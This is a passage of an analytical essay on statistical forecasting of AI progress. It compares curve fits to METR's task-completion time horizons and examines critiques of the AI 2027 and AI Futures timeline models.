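The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

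p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 1/2 when t equals h. β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the system's results most probable. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)¹ᐟᵝ.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6. The curve gives the system a 98% chance of success on one-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the system works on the tasks. METR also warns that the horizon applies to self-contained software tasks and not to everything a person can do in 12 hours.

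To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. A straight line here means that h grows exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR has revised the measurements twice in ways that affect comparisons between curves. In January 2026 it replaced the original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. In March 2026 it removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes from the fitting procedure, which lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

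### A line and a quadratic through six systems

Six of METR's values from January 2026 are enough to show how the scores from earlier sections work on this series. One candidate curve is a straight line in log₂ minutes, which means exponential growth. The other adds a squared term, so the doubling time can shorten (superexponential growth).

| System | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Line | Quadratic |
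|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 83 | 72 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 105 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 123 | 116 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 175 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 287 | 349 |

The line implies that task length doubles every 153 days. Under the quadratic, the doubling time falls from 220 days at GPT-4's release to 112 days at Opus 4.5's release. The sum of squared errors, with task length measured in log₂ minutes, is 0.47 for the line and 0.31 for the quadratic.

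If the scatter in log₂ minutes is bell-shaped and its size is fitted separately for each model, the quadratic's best-fit likelihood is higher by 3 × log₂(0.466/0.306), or 1.8 bits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts 1.3 bits for the quadratic's extra parameter, leaving it ahead by 0.5 bits, or 1.4 to 1. AICc, the small-sample version of Akaike's criterion, subtracts 21.6 bits and puts the line ahead by 19.8 bits, which would be odds of nearly a million to one.

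The huge gap comes from AICc's small-sample correction. With six observations, the correction's denominator, n − K − 1, is 2 for the line and 1 for the quadratic, so the correction adds 12 to the line's score and 40 to the quadratic's. For a cubic, the denominator would be zero. AICc estimates how badly a fitted curve will forecast if we treat its estimated coefficients and scatter as exact, and the quadratic's four estimates can be badly wrong when they come from six observations. This is a good reason to distrust the fitted quadratic, but it is not million-to-one evidence that growth is exponential.

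The marginal likelihood is less extreme but depends on the prior for the curvature. The estimated curvature is only 1.25 times its standard error. If we treat the scatter as known and use a normal prior centred on zero, the marginal likelihood favours the quadratic over the line by at most about 1.06 to 1, whatever the prior's width. With a prior ten times as wide as the standard error, it favours the line by 4.6 to 1.

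Opus 4.6 provides an out-of-sample test. For its release date, the line predicts about 400 minutes and the quadratic about 550, while METR measured 719. The standard forecast distributions for these regressions, which allow for scatter and uncertainty in the coefficients, give 90% intervals of 221 to 725 minutes for the line and 233 to 1,320 for the quadratic. The measured value is just inside the line's interval. The quadratic gave it 3.5 times the probability density that the line did, an advantage of 1.8 bits.

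This test isn't quite fair because METR measured Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes after the March correction, and the other six values come from before it. If, for example, the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and left the other five unchanged, the quadratic's advantage in fit would fall from 1.8 bits to 0.3, and BIC would favour the line by 1 bit.

A difference of this size in one measurement would also change long-range forecasts. When fitted to the January values, the line implies a horizon of about 130 hours for November 2027, and the quadratic implies about 1,230 hours.

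### The sigmoid and the choice of scale

In a 2025 paper, METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A fourth candidate is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. METR considers it a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It also notes that when a sigmoid is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

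In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading systems. Its inflection point, where the horizon in minutes grows fastest, was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues measured this error in raw minutes, which favours the sigmoid in two ways. First, they fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential in logarithms, so only the sigmoid was fitted to the measure used to compare the curves. Second, raw minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest systems. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 8 minutes for a system with a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. In the six-system example, the line misses Claude 3.7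 Sonnet by the most in logarithms but GPT-5 by the most in minutes.

The scale also implies a model of the errors. If every system's horizon had the same scatter in minutes, the improvement from 340 to 27 would amount to 27 bits over 15 systems, before any penalty for the sigmoid's extra parameter. But then the scatter for GPT-2, which could only do tasks of a few seconds, would have to be several minutes. Errors proportional to the horizon are much more plausible. We can still compare curves with different kinds of error fairly if we convert their likelihoods to the same scale. A density of f per doubling at horizon h equals a density of f/(h ln 2) per minute.

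The same paper also shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues fitted a second model, in which overall capability is the product of a base model's capability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models with OpenAI's o1. When both parts grow exponentially, the mean squared error is 2,875. METR's exponential is a special case of this model, with the boost set to zero, so if both had been fitted by the same criterion, the model's error could not have exceeded the exponential's 340. Its error was higher because the researchers fitted it to the pass-or-fail results of individual tasks. They acknowledge that the different criteria make the comparison unfair and that all their tests are in-sample. They claim only that a plateau is a plausible alternative.

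Later measurements provide a better test. Ge and colleagues don't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but their other figures limit it. A mean squared error of 27.4 over 15 systems means the curve misses no system by more than 20 minutes, so the curve was at most at 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was after the inflection point, when a sigmoid is above half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be below 315 minutes. Raising this limit in proportion to GPT-5's increase on the newer task suite gives only about 490 minutes, well below the 719 that METR measured for Opus 4.6 eight months after the supposed inflection.

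METR's best estimates contradict the published sigmoid, although the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 leaves a small chance that it still holds. A refitted sigmoid with a later inflection and a higher ceiling could match the new data. Because sigmoids can be refitted this way, they are hard to refute as a class, but the class also deserves no credit for predicting a particular date.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, then levels off. In their fit, base models reached their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The product model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier data could hardly distinguish the two. On this view, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives,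 and a curve fitted to past horizons gives no direct information about that.

### Hyperbolic growth

A hyperbolic curve, like Roodman's curve for world output, becomes infinite on a finite date. One online post uses AIC to argue for hyperbolic growth in a human-relative horizon, which compares an AI system's success with people's. A hyperbola is a more natural choice for this horizon than for METR's, because a system that does at least as well as people at every task length could have an infinite human-relative horizon while its METR horizon is still finite. But AIC can only compare models of the same data, so the post's result doesn't show which curve fits METR's horizons better.

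A hyperbola can also fit well while the date at which it becomes infinite remains uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model with an explicit singularity date to METR's results. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the results provided practically no evidence about it.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

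Moss fitted the task results and the trend together using item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In the model, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, which depends on the task's length but can differ between tasks of the same length. Moss tried four shapes for how ability changes with release date.

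| Shape | Parameters | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never | – |

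Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The four shapes' leave-one-out predictive scores (ELPD-LOO) differ by at most about 6 points. Moss concludes that we can't tell from the data whether growth is exponential or superexponential, so the answer depends mainly on one's priors.

A difference of six points, or 8.7 bits, would mean odds of 400 to 1 if the scores were log marginal likelihoods. But these are leave-one-out scores, and differences between them can have large standard errors, as the coin example showed. They also test the shape of the trend only weakly, because only one result is hidden at a time and the same system's results on other tasks already show how capable it is, whatever the shape of the trend.

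If the scores are tied, we have to choose between the curves by simplicity, which has a large effect on the forecast. With equal priors on the linear and quadratic shapes, the combined mean date for a 125-year horizon is about April 2031. If we lower the quadratic's prior by 3 bits, the date is about April 2032. The saturating curve is a bigger problem, because most of any probability we give it goes to the horizon never reaching 125 years.

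A METR researcher replied that the group's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older systems, and the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points. The longer record has a bend at roughly the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, that no single smooth curve fits well. A line with a break would fit better, but it needs extra bits to specify the second slope and the date of the break. The date takes 5.2 bits if the break could equally well have come in any of 36 months.

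Moss also found much lower 80% horizons than METR had. If tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, a system can have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty but a much lower success rate across all one-hour tasks. Moss's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes across all tasks, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. METR researchers answered that their logistic curve already reflects much of this variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suggested that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty.

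The size of this gap affects forecasts less than the shape of the trend does. Using the success rate across all tasks delays the mean date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months under a linear trend and 10 months under a quadratic one. Changing from a linear to a quadratic trend brings that date forward by almost three years.

### Measurement error at the top of the task suite

We can estimate a system's horizon well if it can easily do some tasks and clearly can't do others. No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so few are beyond the best systems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If we add an error of about this size to both forecasts in the six-system example, the quadratic's 1.8-bit advantage on Opus 4.6 shrinks to about 0.3 bits.

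In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined how much the horizons depend on reasonable changes to the analysis, in work for METR. Opus 4.6's horizon is one of the most sensitive to these changes because it is so close to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's current method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
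| Same slope β for every system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is surprising because better performance on short tasks lowers the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there are strong evidence against a steep curve. These failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere, which raises predicted success on long tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

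The private-tasks result depends on even fewer observations. Only about 15% of the suite is public, but that part includes all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the results are probably legitimate. For most other systems, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

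A few tasks can therefore determine which curve made the better forecast. The quadratic's forecast was closer to 719 minutes, and with that value the new observation favours the quadratic by 1.8 bits. Replacing 719 with the private-task value of 431 makes the line's forecast closer, and the observation then favours the line by 0.8 bits.

Some of the errors also tend to make exponential growth look superexponential. Task lengths are noisy: Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates for tasks without a timed success are within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. This inflates the horizons of systems near the top of the suite and hardly affects the others. Barry found that adjusting for noise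 made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. The old penalty on steep slopes had a similar effect to the noise, since it raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones.

A curve comparison should include each system's measurement error and allow for errors that the top systems share, so that these errors aren't mistaken for acceleration. The six-system example doesn't account for the difference in how well GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were measured.

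The average growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons or the curvature. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves a log-scale trend up or down without changing its slope. But if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

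### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's logistic curve that each doubling in task length is an equal step in difficulty. They instead fitted a flexible curve for difficulty, shared by all AI systems, to results from 228 tasks and 26 systems.

Their curve is close to METR's assumption for most task lengths but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

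Nguyen and Fithian tested the flexible curve by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with four proper scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Two versions of their model beat a logistic baseline on all 12 combinations, mostly because they did better on systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes. The baseline used one slope for all systems, the version that had performed best in Barry's tests. Hiding whole families makes this a harder test than hiding single results, but it provides little evidence about the trend because the models don't use release dates.

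They also found that repeated attempts contain less information than they seem to. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Treating the eight or so attempts at each task as separate observations would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence, like entering the coin tosses twice.

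The flat region makes an exponential trend harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's published horizons rise exponentially. Their model also scores each system's ability without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly match the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). So METR's straight line may describe ability on this set of tasks well, while better estimates of the horizon would rise more quickly through the flat region.

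Extrapolation depends on how difficulty increases with task length, and nobody knows how it increases beyond 30 hours. Suppose AI ability keeps rising at a constant rate. The horizon will grow superexponentially when systems reach month-long tasks if those are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, but its growth will slow down if they are much more difficult. A quadratic fitted to past horizons can't predict either change because its curvature comes from shorter tasks. A prior about its future curvature therefore needs to include a view about the difficulty of longer tasks as well as the pace of AI progress.

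### Measurements since the suite filled up

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Such values can show that growth has continued, but not how fast.

In November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Continued growth is further evidence against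 a plateau in mid-2025, at least for tasks that a program can check, but it does not settle whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

Other measures give some evidence of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, that Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

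Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, for which the data before reasoning models cover only about a year. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training, so the acceleration may not extend to other work. These indexes are also not in minutes, so a faster rise in one doesn't translate directly into curvature in the time horizon.

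OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks from its researchers' everyday work on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

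We can roughly check this by putting OpenAI's four percentages into METR's logistic formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These horizons are all extrapolated below the range of the data, especially the 80% ones, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam could be right about the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon is growing nearly as fast as on METR's chart. The success curve became shallower, so a forecast of when AI can do reliable work needs a model of how β changes as well as a trend for h.

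## Simulation models with parameters set by judgement

A curve fitted to time horizons has only one input, the date, so it can't represent AI systems speeding up AI research, or companies running short of money for larger data centres. Simulation models include such causes, but nobody has measured how strong many of them are, so forecasters set those values by judgement. The best-known example accompanied AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027.

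### The model behind AI 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers.

The simpler of the two models starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. It adds some months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal systems have over public ones. It also shortens the whole period because AI does a growing share of the research. The simulation repeats this thousands of times with parameter values drawn from ranges each forecaster chose, and the resulting dates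 form the forecast.

| Parameter | Median (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, from several measured trends |
| Form of growth (Lifland) | 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% slower than exponential | Judgement |
| Change in doubling time if growth is not exponential | 10% per doubling (no range) | Judgement |
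| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| Delay for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of internal systems | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder (Lifland) | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Judgement |

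Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. The two forecasters' medians for the required horizon differ by a factor of 80.

Lifland gives more weight to the other model, which begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would roughly match the best human's score on RE-Bench. They then divided the remaining progress needed to reach a superhuman coder into seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

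| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap is typical of how they reached these numbers. He guessed that removing a form of feedback from RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work can offer much less feedback, and then by 10% to 50% because progress on the earlier gaps would already have closed part of this one. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

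In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the simpler model and December 2028 in the model with gaps. Jurkovic's median was 2027 in both, and FutureSearch's was 2032 in the model with gaps. Their overall medians, which also allowed for factors outside the models, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### The shape of the superexponential curve

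In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. His or her main target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

T(n) = T₀ (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T₀ is the length of the first doubling. However large n is, the total stays below 10T₀. With T₀ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, wherever it started and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs.

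The starting horizon, the model's best-measured input, therefore has little effect on the result. We can see this by calculating how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement without any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superexponential result by only eight months. When someone ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

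Lifland and Jurkovic include Lifland's reply to this point. He argues that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so anyone who lowers one should lower the other. In a May 2025 update, he gave growth a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start and a rising chance of becoming so as horizons lengthen. He also added uncertainty about the 10%. These and other changes moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the simpler model's forecast and 8 to the other's.

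The forecasters defended superexponential growth by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. The physicist doubted this for AI systems, which learn from examples, because examples of short tasks are far more plentiful. The physicist also calculated that the median curve takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a fast jump. The forecasters' argument is a plausible reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish a rate of 10% per doubling, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on the rate. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

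Another argument in the original forecast turned out to support the opposite conclusion. Companies seem to have shortened the delay between finishing a system and releasing it. If so, older systems were finished longer before their release than newer ones, and plotting capabilities by release date exaggerates how fast they have grown. The forecasters agreed to remove the argument.

### Running the model backwards

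The physicist also checked the model against the past, which the forecasters hadn't done. The code calculates the speed of algorithmic progress as

v = m₀ (m₁/m₀)ˣ

Here m₀ is the speed-up that AI already provides (about 1.1), m₁ is the speed-up from a superhuman coder, and x is the share of the distance already covered. The model averages v with 1 because AI research doesn't speed up the growth of computing power.

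Before the simulation's start in 2025, x is negative and v is below 1. If the model is run back to 2022, it implies that overall progress then was about 0.6 times its 2024 rate, and so sped up by about two-thirds by 2024. Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Six months later, the forecasters reported a bug in this formula. They had meant to interpolate the excess over 1, which gives

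v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) [(m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)]ˣ

With m₀ at 1.1 and m₁ at 8.5, the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months. The intended formula never falls below 1, so it wouldn't have produced the physicist's strange result for 2022. A routine hindcast before publication could therefore have exposed the bug.

The physicist found that, with the speed-ups included, the median exponential curve matched METR's earlier measurements only loosely, and the median superexponential curve hardly matched them at all. Even the "exponential" option was superexponential in practice, because AI research sped it up. The forecasters agreed that they should have made this clear.

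They also conceded that the simulation hadn't produced a graph that they and their colleagues had shared to compare new AI systems with AI 2027. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%, and the original version left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. New measurements near the graph's line were therefore no evidence for the model.

There was a similar misunderstanding about RE-Bench. The forecast included an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with its ceiling set at about 2.0, which reached the target in 2026. But the simulation used dates that each forecaster had judged separately instead of this curve. Lifland's 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031. When the physicist fitted the ceiling as well, the curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached. The forecasters reasonably replied that a ceiling this low made no sense, since known solutions score 1.0. Their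 reply also shows that the scores alone couldn't determine the date.

### Six stories for the same points

The physicist drew six curves for the 80% horizon, without endorsing any of them, to show how little the past constrains such models. Each arguably fits METR's data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points.

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
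|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with speed-ups, at Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The top two have almost certainly failed. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, far short of completing 80% of six-week tasks. But this failure counts only slightly against the full AI 2027 model, because the curve uses the median of every parameter, while the full model gave substantial probability to much slower combinations of parameter values.

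The forecasters paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes but kept their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They considered their model the least bad available and said no one could yet test every important part of it against data.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a successor, the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI does all the research and may go on to reach superintelligence.

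The central quantity is effective compute E, the product of training compute C and software efficiency S:

E = C × S

dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵝ × R

R, research effort, is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and computing power, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. As E grows, AI takes over more of the coding and its research taste improves, so R rises and E grows faster.

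β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R doubles and stays there, software efficiency at first grows twice as fast, but the gain fades as S rises. In the AI 2027 model, such a gain would have lasted forever.

Time horizons are used only to set the effective compute, E, that an Automated Coder needs. The modellers extend METR's trend to the horizon they consider sufficient and take the value of E at that point. Lifland sets this horizon at roughly 130 years of work. Kokotajlo thinks this is far more than necessary and uses a lower figure.

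The modellers drew on past data for the trends in horizons, computing power and staff, and estimated the growth of research taste from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. They describe many of the remaining values as intuitive guesses. Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 in the model, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

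With median parameters, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the older model, which put it in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The modellers attribute about two of those years to smaller speed-ups from AI before the superhuman coder, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to counting the computing power that experiments need, and one to new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 years came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the change came from rethinking the model's structure, so the earlier data had hardly constrained it.

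In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift u, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest form, u − 1 doubles every d months until u reaches the value for an Automated Coder:

months remaining = d × log₂[(u_AC − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 21 months, or May 2028. A present uplift of 1.04, which he considers about the lowest plausible value, gives April 2030. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, gives September 2027. The formula is much simpler than the full model, but it still depends on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

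Kokotajlo found it striking that horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the parameters for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The modellers say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

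### How fast reality has moved

The modellers have also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace by early 2026. In August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The August grading left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the higher estimate doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

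One of those older predictions was that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) calls the outcome remarkably close, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September. But the forecast looked only a few months ahead, and simply extrapolating from earlier scores might have done as well.

The evidence from time horizons is mixed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 80% horizon rose from 15 to about 70 minutes. It doubled roughly every five months, slightly slower than the 4.5 months in the AI 2027 model. The 50% horizon rose from 60 to 719 minutes, doubling in less than four months on average. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) similarly reports growth of about 10 times a year, but predicts that it will slow once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing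 power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's revised task suite and newly measured systems among the reasons Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A pace of 75% can't be used as a likelihood, because the scenario is a single story, faster than its authors' median forecasts, and doesn't include the probability of a slower pace. To score the model, we'd need the probabilities that it and a rival gave to each measured result. Some rivals would give nearly the same probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

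### Which parameters pay a penalty

The physicist counted nine parameters in the simpler AI 2027 model with superexponential growth, and about five more in the model with gaps. METR's original series had only 11 systems. Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions, has eight parameters.

However, counting parameters overstates the penalty. With 11 observations, the Bayesian information criterion penalizes each parameter by 1.7 bits, on the assumption that the data help to determine it. The marginal likelihood penalizes only parameters that affect the probability of the data. If past data are equally probable for every value of a parameter, a wide prior on that parameter gives the same marginal likelihood as a narrow one.

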